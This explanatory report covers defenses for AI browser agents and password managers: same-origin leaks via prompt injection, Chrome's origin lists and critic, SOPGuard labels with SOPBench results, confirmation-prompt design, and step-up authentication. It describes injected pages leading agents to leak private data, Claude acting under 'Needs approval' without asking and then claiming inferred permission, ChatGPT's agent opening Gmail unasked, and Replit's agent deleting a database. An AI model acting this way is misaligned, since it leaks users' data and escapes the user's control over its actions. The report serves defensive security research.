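An agent that can read a frame from another origin and type into the surrounding page can carry data between them. The researchers demonstrated the full theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one test the outer page obtained data from the frame, and in the other the frame obtained data from the outer page. The second direction is more worrying on the real web, because a page full of private information may contain an advertisement in a frame.

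Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same theft. The researchers found no injection that worked on them, but they did not try to develop sophisticated ones. In a simple test, they asked each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, but the other three refused. The refusals came from the models' training, and the researchers expect attackers to keep finding ways around it. The researchers conclude that the same-origin policy in browsers like these is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

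Claude for Chrome is a browser extension with permission to work on every site. It also worried the testers because it would run JavaScript at their request, even inside a frame from another origin. The same-origin policy offers little protection against this, because a script inserted into the bank's page can act there as the bank's own scripts do.

At the other extreme, Firefox's AI Mode gave the model the text of the outer page, without its frames, when the user pressed a button to summarize it. That design is hard to exploit in this way, but it also could not carry out a task such as fetching an invoice.

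Separate sessions may not keep data apart either. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional person named Alice liked. It listed seven, drawing on past conversations and pages they had visited. The researchers found that Atlas and Gemini could also carry chat history from one tab to another. Because an agent may remember a password it has read, a permission that ends with the session protects a revealed password less well than it protects one that the password manager fills in without showing the agent.

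The University of Washington says that Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. According to the paper, OpenAI declined because the report did not include a complete prompt injection attack.

OpenAI has since announced, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, that the Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The study did not test these successors, so the Atlas results may not apply to them.

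### Chrome's origin sets

Google's design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, limits the agent to sites that are relevant to its task. For each session, the browser would keep one list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and another of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, the browser does not send that frame to the model.

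In the invoice errand, power.example would be read-writable. Chrome might make forum.example read-only, since the agent needs to read the advice there but not to post. The hostile post could still mislead the agent, but the agent could not put anything in the reply box. There would be no reason to put bank.example on either list, and leaving it off would also stop the payment that an ordinary origin check allows.

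The model that plans the agent's actions can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function decides whether to add it. This function never sees untrusted page content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. The planner can use pages that the user has deliberately shared, but it still cannot add origins by itself. Chrome similarly separates read calls from write calls for tools outside the web.

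Another model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each action after the planner chooses it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and it approves the action only if it serves the user's goal. For example, it should reject opening a banking site when the task is to fetch an electricity invoice. The planner then receives feedback and makes another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. A variant of the critic also checks new origins before the browser opens them, including when a page attempts a redirect.

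An agent can leak private information through a web address as well as by typing it, because the destination receives the information as soon as the browser opens the address. Chrome therefore uses a fixed rule to restrict addresses written by the model to known, public ones, so the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting that an address contains a secret.

The relevance checks depend on models, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well its method resists hostile input. Keeping page content away from the critic helps, but the proposed action comes from a planner that has read the page, so an attacker may still influence what the critic sees. Some tasks also make a sensitive site relevant. If the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill through bank.example, the agent needs write access to that site, and the origin check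 would not stop a payment to the wrong account. The critic would have to catch the error, or the user would when Chrome asks them to confirm the payment.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker said the company wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. He did not explain how this version treats reading. If a single list governs both reading and typing, Chrome cannot let the agent read a forum without also letting it post there. If the list governs only typing, the agent may read frames that have nothing to do with its task.

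In University of Washington tests soon afterwards, Gemini read frames from other origins. This doesn't settle the question, because the testers had asked for summaries of the page and Chrome may have treated its frames as relevant.

Google's later accounts also do not establish whether Chrome has added a separate read-only set. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that the agent, auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the security team was tuning its defenses based on real use and had built more sets of test attacks. In August, Berschadski (2026) again described the critic and the limit to relevant origins in *Future Mode Part 2*. Neither Bawa nor Berschadski mentions a separate read-only set.

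### SOPGuard's origin labels

Chrome's lists control which sites an agent may use, but they do not track individual pieces of data. If power.example and bank.example are both writable, an agent restricted only by the lists could copy a bank balance into the electricity company's contact form. SOPGuard addresses this by attaching an origin to everything the agent reads. Wang and colleagues built it into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser.

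1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content in a database and labels it with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from stored content, such as a summary or a calculation, SOPGuard records which entries it used and gives the result all of their labels.
3. When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
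4. If any label differs, SOPGuard holds the action back and shows a pop-up that names the origins involved. The user can approve or deny the action.

The second step uses a union of sets. If $J_r$ is the set of entries that went into a result $r$, and $O_j$ is the set of origin labels on entry $j$, then the labels on the result are

$$O_r = \bigcup_{j \in J_r} O_j$$

Suppose the user also asks the agent how much money will be left after the electricity bill. The agent has already read the forum post, and it now reads the invoice and the bank balance.

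| Entry | Content | Made from | Origin labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice for 80 euros | Read on power.example | {power.example} |
| 2 | Balance of 500 euros | Read on bank.example | {bank.example} |
| 3 | Advice on finding invoices | Read on forum.example | {forum.example} |
| 4 | 420 euros left after the bill | Entries 1 and 2 | {power.example, bank.example} |

For entry 4, the formula gives $O_4 = O_1 \cup O_2$, which contains power.example and bank.example. If the hostile post leads the agent to publish that figure on forum.example, SOPGuard asks the user because neither label matches the destination. It would also ask if the agent wrote entry 4 on any other site, including bank.example, because no destination can match both labels. The invoice amount has only the power.example label, so the agent can enter it on power.example without a prompt.

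SOPGuard works out which entries the agent used to produce each new result and gives the result only their labels. A simpler system could give every new result the labels of everything the agent had read. It would never miss a source, but it would ask for approval far too often. After one visit to the forum, even typing "March invoice" into the search box on power.example would require approval.

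SOPGuard's labels record where the agent read a piece of data, which may not be where the data belongs. If the agent reveals the bank password in the web vault, SOPGuard labels the password with the vault's origin. It would then prompt the user before the agent typed the password on forum.example, but also on bank.example, where the password belongs. It would not prevent the reveal itself, because reading a page does not trigger the check.

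The check would apparently miss a password that the user pastes into the chat, because the password comes from no web page and so has no label to compare with the destination. A password that the password manager fills in without the agent seeing it also has no label, but the manager has already checked the site. The two checks therefore work best together, with the password manager covering stored logins and labels covering what the agent reads elsewhere.

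The largest weakness is that a language model assigns the labels on derived data. SOPGuard can label a page with certainty from its address, but it relies on the agent's own model to identify which entries went into a calculation or summary. Some mistakes are harmless. If the model omits the invoice from the sources of entry 4, the bank.example label remains, and SOPGuard still stops the agent from posting the figure on the forum. If it omits the bank balance instead, entry 4 appears to come only from power.example, and the agent can send it to the electricity company without asking the user.

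### What the SOPBench tests found

Wang and colleagues tested SOPGuard with SOPBench, a benchmark they designed to measure how often agents carry private data to another origin. The private data came from ten kinds of site, including banks, pharmacies and email services. The destinations were pages modeled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most pages were synthetic, which avoided exposing anyone's real information. In the main test, an agent completed an ordinary task involving private data, then visited a destination that contained an injected instruction to disclose the data.

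The researchers tested five agents without SOPGuard: Comet, Atlas, BrowserOS, and two older research systems called VisualWebArena and SeeAct. They ran the three open-source agents 100 times for each of the 50 combinations of source and destination. Testing Comet and Atlas required manual work, so the researchers ran them three times per combination. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the injected instruction requested, so partial leaks did not count.

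All five agents leaked data. The published results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs for Atlas and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The destination made a large difference. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked personnel records to the Reddit page in only 3% of runs, but it leaked nine of the ten kinds of data to Google Forms every time. The agent may have been less likely to treat a form's request as suspicious because forms are meant to collect information. In a smaller test with saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS leaked data in 40 to 100% of runs, depending on the pages and the model.

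A separate test, with no attacker, used the earlier example of an agent that summarizes the whole page, including an embedded frame, into a text box on the outer site. BrowserOS, the only agent tested this way, carried data across origins in every run with each of three models. When the agent visited separate pages in turn, without an injected instruction, the researchers saw no violations. Without an attacker, then, leaks occurred in these tests only when the agent took "the whole page" to include the embedded frame.

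With SOPGuard, the violation rate in BrowserOS fell to 0.00 both with and without an attacker. Tasks took only 2.07 to 5.79% longer on average, or about three seconds at both ends of that range. On three general benchmarks of browsing ability, no average score changed by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no difference was statistically significant. SOPGuard also makes the model more expensive to run, because the model has to infer labels as well as do the task.

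To test the labels, the researchers gave the agent data from two to ten origins and asked it for a series of results, each of which could build on earlier ones. Human annotators determined the correct labels. The score for each result was the number of labels in both the correct set and the model's set, divided by the number in either. If the correct labels are power.example and bank.example and the model gives only power.example, the score is 1/2.

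GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 had average scores of at least 0.955 for every number of origins tested, and o3 made no errors with two, four or six. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. These scores are good, but a security check that is right 95% of the time will still fail regularly if the agent works all day. Wang and colleagues warn that SOPGuard may not carry over to weaker models.

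An attacker who knows about SOPGuard could also try to corrupt the labels. The researchers tested this on 100 cases. Attacks written by hand barely raised the violation rate, while attacks refined automatically raised it slightly and needed many more attempts. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

Tracking data still looks more dependable than detecting hostile pages. Wang and colleagues tested five programs that detect prompt injection, and none had both few missed attacks and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost no attacks but flagged between 6 and 44% of clean pages, depending on the kind of site. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64% of hostile pages. Chrome also scans pages for injections, but Parker describes this scan as one of several layers and admits that it cannot catch everything. An injection detector would not have helped in the frame test, because that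 test contained no injection.

The violation rate of 0.00 excludes transfers that the user approves. Wang and colleagues argue that approval turns an automatic transfer into a manual one, like copying and pasting. The study used human annotators to check labels and completed tasks, but it describes no participants who answered the pop-ups. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard detected the transfers in the benchmark and held them back, but not how many of them a person would have approved.

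## What a valid confirmation needs

A confirmation is valid only if a person explicitly approves one described action before it happens, through a channel that neither the page nor the agent controls. SOPGuard treats a transfer between sites as authorized once the user approves it, and 1Password releases a login to Claude on the same basis, so both rely heavily on one click. That click is weak evidence of what the user wanted if a hostile page drew the button or the prompt didn't identify the password.

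### What does not count as confirmation

A notification tells the user about an action but does not block it. Chrome's agent keeps a work log of its steps, and Parker notes that the user can pause or stop the task at any time. 1Password records each login it grants to Claude in the account's usage history. These records help a user who is watching or who later wants to know what happened. But if the log shows that the agent has posted the bank password on forum.example, the user can only change the password, and someone may already have used it.

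A standing approval is a permission that the user gives once and that covers later actions. Chrome's list of sites where Gemini may sign in automatically works this way. The user may have approved a site weeks ago for a different task. If an injected instruction later sends the agent to that site, Chrome doesn't ask the user to confirm the sign-in.

A "yes" typed in the agent's chat is easy to mistake for valid confirmation. The language model has to interpret the message, possibly with a hostile page in the same context. It could take a "yes, go on" meant for a download as consent to a sign-in somewhere else. The password manager would then have only the agent's report that the user had agreed.

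*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a similar failure without any attacker. The researchers connected the Claude chatbot to a test Gmail account and set the creation of drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the researchers' prompt. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the log is much stronger, and the researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July 2026. An unwanted draft is harmless, but the same inference about a password could cause the user to lose an account.

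Sometimes the software doesn't require a person to give the confirmation. In agent-browser, a command-line tool that AI agents use to operate a browser, a developer can choose which actions need approval. The tool's *Security* page describes one mode in which a person answers a question in the terminal and another in which the program running the agent sends the answer. That program may well ask a person first, but the tool can't check whether it did.

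### Six conditions

The table sets out what a confirmation needs before it can protect a password, using the errand of fetching an invoice from power.example.

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The prompt appears on a trusted path, which neither the page nor the agent can imitate, read or operate | A page disguises the prompt, or the agent presses "approve" itself |
| The prompt names the item, the receiving site, the requester and the kind of release | The user thinks of the electricity login and approves the bank login, or approves a reveal while expecting a fill |
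| The approval covers exactly that release, in that session | The agent uses a "yes" about power.example to sign in at bank.example |
| The request and the approval both expire | An approval from the afternoon still works at midnight |
| Silence counts as refusal | The agent goes ahead while the user is at lunch |
| The agent's stated reason appears as an unverified claim | A forum post supplies a reassuring explanation and the user takes it for the password manager's own |

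### Keeping the prompt out of the page's reach

In its August 2025 advisory on clickjacking, 1Password acknowledged that the menus its extension adds to a web page share the page's visual space, so a malicious page can cover or imitate them to trick the user into triggering autofill. The company prototyped several defenses and studied those of other password managers but found no complete fix. Some defenses failed in certain browsers, and others broke legitimate sites.

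Credit cards were unaffected because 1Password always shows a confirmation for them, and the browser draws it where the page can't reach it. This confirmation meets the first condition with respect to web pages.

The optional alerts for logins and other items work the same way, but some legitimate sites block pop-ups. According to 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts*, the extension then fills nothing and may seem unresponsive, although the user can still start the fill from the extension's window. This failure is annoying but safe, because the extension doesn't treat a missing prompt as approval.

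Some agents can control parts of the browser that a web page cannot, or even the whole screen, so they might press the button in a browser alert themselves. 1Password for Claude therefore asks for confirmation in the desktop app and requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, which a click cannot satisfy. Hale reports that for the agents 1Password added in October 2026, users approve each login request on a trusted device.

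### How 1Password for Claude identifies the requester

A confirmation prompt can reliably name the requester only if the password manager can verify which program is making the request. When the 1Password and Claude desktop apps first pair, 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system to check that the Claude app has a valid signature, that its signing identity is on a list of trusted partners, and that Anthropic's verified developer team published it. Another program that calls itself Claude would fail these checks.

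1Password then shows a pairing prompt with the names of the verified app and the requested account. According to 1Password's set-up instructions, the user authorizes the pairing with Touch ID or the account password. 1Password remembers the pairing, so it is a standing permission, but it only allows Claude to request logins.

The Claude app also declares an identifier for each new agent session, and 1Password ties the session's cryptographic keys to that identifier. A login granted to one session is therefore invisible to the others. For example, a second session opened to plan a holiday cannot use the login approved for the invoice.

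1Password has to trust the Claude app to report its sessions accurately, and lists this as an accepted risk. It argues that a compromised app could send requests but would still need the user to approve each release in a prompt that names the app. This offers limited protection because the prompt would name the genuine Claude app, which the user expects to see. The user would have to notice something wrong with the item or the site.

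### From a request to an approved login

When Claude reaches a login page, it sends 1Password a request describing what it wants to do, such as signing in to power.example, and can add a short reason. 1Password treats every part of the request as untrusted. It uses the request only to look up matching entries, and it displays the wording as plain text so that Claude cannot make its message look like part of 1Password's own window.

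If Claude is wrong about the site, the later origin check limits the damage, but 1Password has no comparable check on the reason Claude gives for its request. Suppose Claude is working on an invoice and requests the bank login "to verify your billing details" because a post on forum.example told it to. 1Password can establish which entry Claude requested and which app the request came from, but only the user can recognize that the invoice task doesn't require the bank login.

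Help Net Security's *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials* (2026) reports that once the task ends, Claude must ask again before using the same login. The approved login stays available during the session, so the approval is looser than the single release in the table. This matters less than it would for a revealed password, because Claude never sees the password.

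Other agents may ask for approval less often. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) reports that 1Password for Agents was announced on 22 October and that how often users are asked for approval varies by integration. 1Password warns customers of this too. Someone used to Claude's prompts cannot assume that Meta's Muse or SpaceXAI's Grok Bot will ask at the same points.

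### Expiry and unanswered requests

A user can judge a request most easily while the task is fresh in mind. If the prompt stays open until evening, it may be waiting beside three others, and the user may approve them all to clear the screen. In agent-browser, a request is automatically denied if nobody answers it within 60 seconds. If a developer configures the tool to ask for confirmation but runs it where nobody can respond, such as in an automated script, it denies the request immediately.

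These protections are optional, and agent-browser doesn't restrict an agent's actions by default. A 60-second limit would also be short for someone who has left the room while an agent works. But after a needless refusal, the agent only has to ask again.

The page may also change between the approval and the release. For example, power.example could redirect the browser to another address while the user reads the prompt. agent-browser has a login mode that keeps the current page open. In this mode, it compares the page's origin with the saved address before filling anything, and again before each field. Without the repeated check, an approval for one site could release a password on another.

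### A poor prompt and a good one

Suppose the agent has reached the login form at power.example. A poor prompt might appear inside the web page, like this:

> **Your assistant needs your permission**
>
> I need access to your account to finish your task securely.
>
> Buttons: Always allow / OK

A good prompt would appear in the password manager's own window:

> **Fill your password on power.example?**
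>
> Login: Electricity account, anna@mail.example
>
> Receiving site: https://power.example
>
> Requested by: Example Agent (verified app), session started at 14:52
>
> The agent will not see the password.
>
> Explanation from the agent, which we cannot verify: "Sign in to download last month's invoice."
>
> This approval covers one sign-in. The request expires in 60 seconds.
>
> Buttons: Refuse / Fill once

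The poor prompt would look the same if a forum post had sent the agent to bank.example. A user who presses "OK" for the electricity company would have no reason not to press it for the bank. The good prompt's heading would change to "Fill your password on bank.example?", so a user who had asked only for an invoice could see that something was wrong.

The good prompt names the login as well as the site because a person may have several accounts on one site, such as their own electricity account and one they manage for a parent. It also specifies the kind of release, because "access" could mean either a fill or a reveal. For a request to read the password, the heading should be "Show your password to Example Agent?", which most people would probably think about for longer. Even careful wording can mislead a hurried reader. 1Password published a screenshot of a prompt that reads "Allow 1Password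 to fill in Claude", which correctly identifies the app and the action but could suggest that the password goes to Claude.

The requester's name and session start time help a user who runs several agents at once. AgentSecret, a small project that handles approvals for coding agents on a Mac, exists because its developer found that Touch ID alone gives too little context when many agents run in parallel. Its prompt shows the exact secret, the agent's reason and the command that will receive the secret. The command takes the place of a receiving site, which a command-line program doesn't have.

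The poor prompt consists entirely of the agent's own text, including the assurance that everything is secure. The good prompt gives the facts that the password manager has checked, followed by the agent's explanation, labeled as such. The password manager cannot verify the user's original instruction either, so the prompt gives only the session's start time.

The prompt should offer a "Fill once" button, which describes what will happen. An "Always allow" button would turn a decision about one invoice into a standing approval, and it would sit where a user in a hurry will click. Because the prompt expires, the user can safely ignore it.

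### Fixed lists and a model's judgment

Software also has to decide when to ask. Parker describes three triggers for confirmation in Chrome's agent:

- Chrome asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites or sites with personal medical information. It checks the address against a fixed list.
- It asks before the agent signs in to a site through Google Password Manager.
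- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

A model has to judge whether an action is consequential, and it can get this wrong. A button labeled "Continue" may open another page or complete an order, and Parker says Google is still working on edge cases and gray areas. A lookup in a fixed list gives the same answer whatever the page contains, but the list covers only the sites somebody has put on it. It may include bank.example but omit a small clinic's booking page, where only the model's judgment could trigger a confirmation.

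The forum post that tells the agent to make a payment at bank.example can trigger up to three confirmations. If the bank is on the list, Chrome asks the user before the agent opens the site and again before it signs in with the stored password. The agent should also pause for confirmation before making the payment. If the user is already signed in to the bank, only the password confirmation is skipped. The legitimate task at power.example would probably trigger only the password confirmation.

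For stored passwords, a fixed trigger is clearly better. The password manager can request confirmation whenever it is about to release a secret, so no model has to recognize when confirmation is needed. Other actions are harder to handle this way. In agent-browser, for example, the `click` category includes both opening a menu and pressing "Pay now", so a developer who relies on it must require approval for every click or for none. But retrieving a login through a vault plug-in has its own category, so the developer can require approval for that alone.

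### Approval per action, plan, session or policy

A user can approve each action as it comes up, or approve a broader set of actions in advance. Broader approvals mean fewer interruptions but leave more decisions to the agent.

| Form of approval | In the invoice errand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | The user approves each page, click and sign-in | The user may stop reading the prompts |
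| Per plan | Before the agent starts, the user approves "sign in at power.example and download the invoice" | The plan didn't include a visit to the forum, so the agent must ask again or exceed it |
| Per session | The user lets the agent use the power.example login until the errand ends | The agent can use the login again for something the user didn't ask for |
| Written policy | The user has written that agents may use logins for utilities but never for banks | The rule may miss a case, or a model may misread it |

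In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that no existing approach gives strong protection with little effort from the user. They examined 59 papers, 26 security plug-ins and 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Of the 21 production systems, 15 asked for approval during a task, 16 let users set limits such as which folders an agent may open, and 14 supported written policies.

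Wang, Li and Tian rate approval during a task as the strongest of these and the most tiring. They say that in Claude Code, a single request to reorganize the login module can set off dozens of approval prompts. Limits set in advance are less tiring, but they tend to widen each time the user chooses "always allow", and only two of the systems offered any way to narrow them again. The paper attributes a July 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, to limits that were too broad.

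Written policies are hard to make both usable and enforceable. Ordinary users can't be expected to write rules in a formal language. They can write instructions in plain English, but then a model has to interpret and follow them, which Wang, Li and Tian call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Having a model translate the instructions into formal rules helps only partly. The research system AgentSpec produced about 71% of the rules it should have.

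Wang, Li and Tian doubt that a second model can replace the user in deciding whether an action matches what the user wants, since an attacker may be able to mislead that model too, and some of the information it needs exists only in the user's head. They expect both problems to persist as models improve. The point about missing information is convincing for passwords. If someone asks only for an invoice, even a better model couldn't tell from the request whether they also want to pay it from bank.example this afternoon.

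Their argument from industry practice is weaker. They found no production system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they take this as evidence that developers have learned to rely on people. But most of the systems they name are coding agents or tools for building agents, and Google had already described such a check for Chrome, the User Alignment Critic, in December 2025. Developers may also have adopted confirmation prompts because they are easy to build, which would be little evidence of how well they work.

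The paper's more useful suggestions are about when to involve the user. One is to ask only about risky actions. In controlled experiments, a research system, RTBAS, did this and stopped every targeted attack, while the agent's usefulness fell by only 2%. Another is to look for unclear points before the task starts, when the user is already thinking about it. For example, the agent could ask whether it may sign in at power.example and whether "get the invoice" includes paying it.

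A model could also draft a policy for the user to edit. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system that predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That accuracy may be good enough for a first draft, but a password manager that relied on such predictions to release logins would get about one decision in seven wrong.

Balancing user effort against protection is easier for stored logins than for coding, because an errand rarely needs more than one or two sign-ins. For example, asking before every password release would add only one prompt to a search for an invoice. It is reasonable to let the agent read and click within the sites that suit the task, and to require the user's approval for each login, payment or other action that the user can't easily reverse.

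### Permission systems in research and in products

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tested in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask users for permission often or to leave decisions to a model that users could hardly see or control.

| Agent | How it handled permission | Problem the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
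| Claude | The user sets each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes decided instead, and the user could not turn this off |
| Claude Cowork | It asks for access to folders on the computer | The user could not withdraw access once granted |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asks before every action that needs permission | The user could not approve anything in advance |
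| ChatGPT, agent mode | It works in a remote browser with no permission settings | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | It asks by default, and the user can switch on review by a model | The setting applied to every tool in the session |

Codex's arrangement is easier to defend than Claude's, because the user chooses whether a model reviews actions and can reverse the choice. The researchers couldn't inspect the code of these products, and the companies may have changed them since the tests.

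Of the 21 research proposals, 12 tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 defined permissions formally, and 12 enforced them by fixed rules or by asking the user, without relying on a model. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other proposed systems learned from each user decision but didn't let the user undo what they had learned, so one hasty click could affect every later request of the same kind.

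A permission limited to a session can last longer than the user expects. In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history, and reopening one restored its access, even if the user thought the permission had ended with the task. 1Password for Claude guards against this with a nine-hour limit, which applies even if the agent never reports that it has finished.

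## Step-up checks that prove a person is present

A step-up check requires fresh proof of identity or presence, such as a fingerprint, before a sensitive action, even though the user has already logged in. A click on "approve" is weak evidence that a person is present, because an agent that controls the browser can click it too.

Such a check may support three separate claims:

- The account holder is present.
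- The proof is recent.
- The person approved this particular action.

Suppose the user touches the fingerprint reader to look up the Wi-Fi password, and twenty seconds later the agent requests the bank password. The user is present and the fingerprint check is recent, but the user hasn't approved anything involving the bank.

An open session alone supports none of the three claims. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers access tokens, which let a program use a service on someone's behalf. It forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present, because a token may stay valid long after the user has left.

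### Asking for the vault password or a fingerprint again

The simplest step-up check is to repeat the unlock. The password manager records when the user last proved who they were, and compares the time since then with a maximum age. If $t_{\text{auth}}$ is the time of the last proof, $t_{\text{now}}$ is the current time and $A$ is the maximum age, the proof is recent enough when

$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{auth}} \le A$$

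The password manager can set a different $A$ for each action, perhaps several hours for filling a login and 60 seconds for revealing a password.

If a password manager accepts a proof of presence for 60 seconds, an agent could use one fingerprint check to reveal every password it can request in that time. The password manager can prevent this by requiring a new proof for each reveal.

Unlike the vault password, a fingerprint leaves no text for an agent to reuse. If the user types the vault password into a web page, an agent that reads password fields may learn it and could enter it again later. The password would then no longer show that a person is present. A password prompt in a separate window is safer than one in a web page if the agent can't read that window.

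NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a process in which the user must respond explicitly to each request. The aim is to make it harder for software, such as malware, to use someone's credentials without their knowledge. Unlocking the laptop or phone doesn't count as a response, although the user may respond with the same finger or PIN that unlocks the device.

A face recognition camera can capture the user's face while they are reading something else, so NIST requires an additional explicit step, such as tapping a physical or on-screen button. An agent that can operate a device's whole screen may be able to press an on-screen button while the user sits in front of the camera, so a physical button or a fingerprint reader is a better choice for that device.

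### The OAuth step-up challenge

OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to an online account without giving it the password. An authorization server signs the user in and issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the server that holds the data. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) specifies how the server that holds the data can demand a stronger or more recent sign-in.

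1. The program requests something sensitive and presents its existing token.
2. The server decides that the sign-in behind the token was too weak or too old. It refuses the request and states what it needs.
3. The program sends the browser to the authorization server with those requirements.
4. The user authenticates again, and the authorization server issues a new token that records how and when.
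5. The program repeats the request with the new token, and the server checks the record before it responds.

A refusal that asks for a fingerprint no more than 60 seconds old might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="fingerprint", max_age="60"
```

The `acr_values` field lists the acceptable kinds of authentication, using names the two servers have agreed on, and `max_age` gives the maximum time since sign-in, in seconds. The new token records the sign-in time in `auth_time`. Renewing a token doesn't change that time, so a program can't use renewal to make an old sign-in look recent. If the user can't meet the requirement, the authorization server should return an error, because another inadequate token would make the program repeat the process.

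The protocol has a weakness when an agent controls the browser, because the new sign-in happens there. Bertocci and Campbell define the relevant event as a user responding to a prompt, but the authorization server may receive only a correct password. In 1Password for Claude, an approved login stays available until the session ends. If the service accepts a password, the agent might have that login filled again and obtain a fresh `auth_time` with no user present. The server should therefore require a method that the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint.

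The new token also doesn't identify the action. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that requires stronger authentication for purchases above a certain value. Their sample token contains the permission `purchase` and the time and kind of sign-in, but no item or price, so the shop needs another way to establish what the buyer agreed to.

### WebAuthn's signed challenge

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys. The user's device, or a separate security key, holds a private key, and the website holds the matching public key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) calls the component that holds the private key an authenticator. To sign a user in, the website sends a long random number called a challenge, and the authenticator signs it. The website checks the signature with the public key.

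Because each challenge is new, an attacker can't record a signature and reuse it later. The authenticator must also have responded after the website sent the challenge, so the proof can't be older than the challenge. If the website accepts responses for only 60 seconds after issuing a challenge, any proof it accepts is at most 60 seconds old.

WebAuthn also binds the signature to a site. The browser passes the site's domain to the authenticator, which uses each key only for the domain it was created for. A counterfeit electricity site on another domain can't obtain a usable signature, even if both the user and the agent mistake it for the real one.

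Like a password manager's domain matching, this binding can extend to a compromised host under the same domain. But the signed data includes the full origin of the requesting page, so the company's server can reject a signature from a host it doesn't use for sign-in.

The authenticator's response contains flags that report what the user did. W3C separates three ideas that people often treat as one:

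| Term | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | Someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it | Who touched it |
| User verification | The authenticator checked a PIN, a fingerprint or something similar | Which person it was, if several share the device |
| User consent | The user agreed to the request, having read and understood the prompt | The authenticator can't measure this |

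A colleague who finds a security key plugged into an unlocked laptop can pass a presence test. User verification would normally stop the colleague, so a website that uses WebAuthn as a step-up check should require verification and confirm that the user-verified flag is set in the response. The default setting is "preferred", which allows a response without verification. Even when the flag is set, the website cannot distinguish between two people who have both enrolled fingerprints on the same laptop.

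The website also relies on the authenticator to set the flag correctly. An authenticator may be a separate device or software on the same computer as the browser. W3C warns that in the extreme case, where the authenticator is part of the browser, its reports may be no more trustworthy than the browser's. This matters if a misled agent can run programs on the computer.

### A password request three hours after the unlock

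Suppose the electricity company now provides invoices only through a desktop program, where no browser extension can fill in the password. At 14:55 the agent asks the password manager to reveal the power.example password. For a reveal, the password manager requires proof of the user's presence that is at most 60 seconds old. The user last gave that proof by unlocking the vault at 11:55, three hours earlier, so the password manager requires a step-up check.

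A fresh fingerprint would satisfy the time limit but wouldn't show what the user approved. The password manager can use the challenge to connect the two. It first writes a description of the action, $a$: "Show the power.example password to Example Agent, in the session started at 14:52." It then picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$c = H(r, a)$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, whose short output changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. The password manager displays the description in its own window and sends $c$ to the authenticator as the challenge. The user reads the description and touches the fingerprint reader, and the authenticator signs $c$.

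Just before revealing the password, the password manager computes $H(r, a')$, where $a'$ describes the action it is about to perform. It reveals the password only if the result equals $c$, the signature is valid, the user-verification flag is set, the fingerprint is no more than 60 seconds old, and the challenge is unused.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent relies on the unlock at 11:55 | Refused, because 10,800 seconds is more than 60 |
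| The user approves at 14:55:20 and the reveal follows two seconds later | Allowed |
| The agent changes the request to the bank password after the user has approved | Refused, because the new description gives a different hash |
| The agent submits the same approval again at 14:55:40 | Refused, because the challenge has been used |
| The agent requests the bank password from the start, and the user touches the reader without reading | Allowed |

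A fingerprint reader can't fix the case in the last row. The signature is genuine, recent and tied to the action on the screen, but the user was expecting a request about electricity. A fingerprint proves that an enrolled person was there, and the bound challenge proves which action the software displayed, but neither shows that the person understood the description or wanted the agent to have the password.

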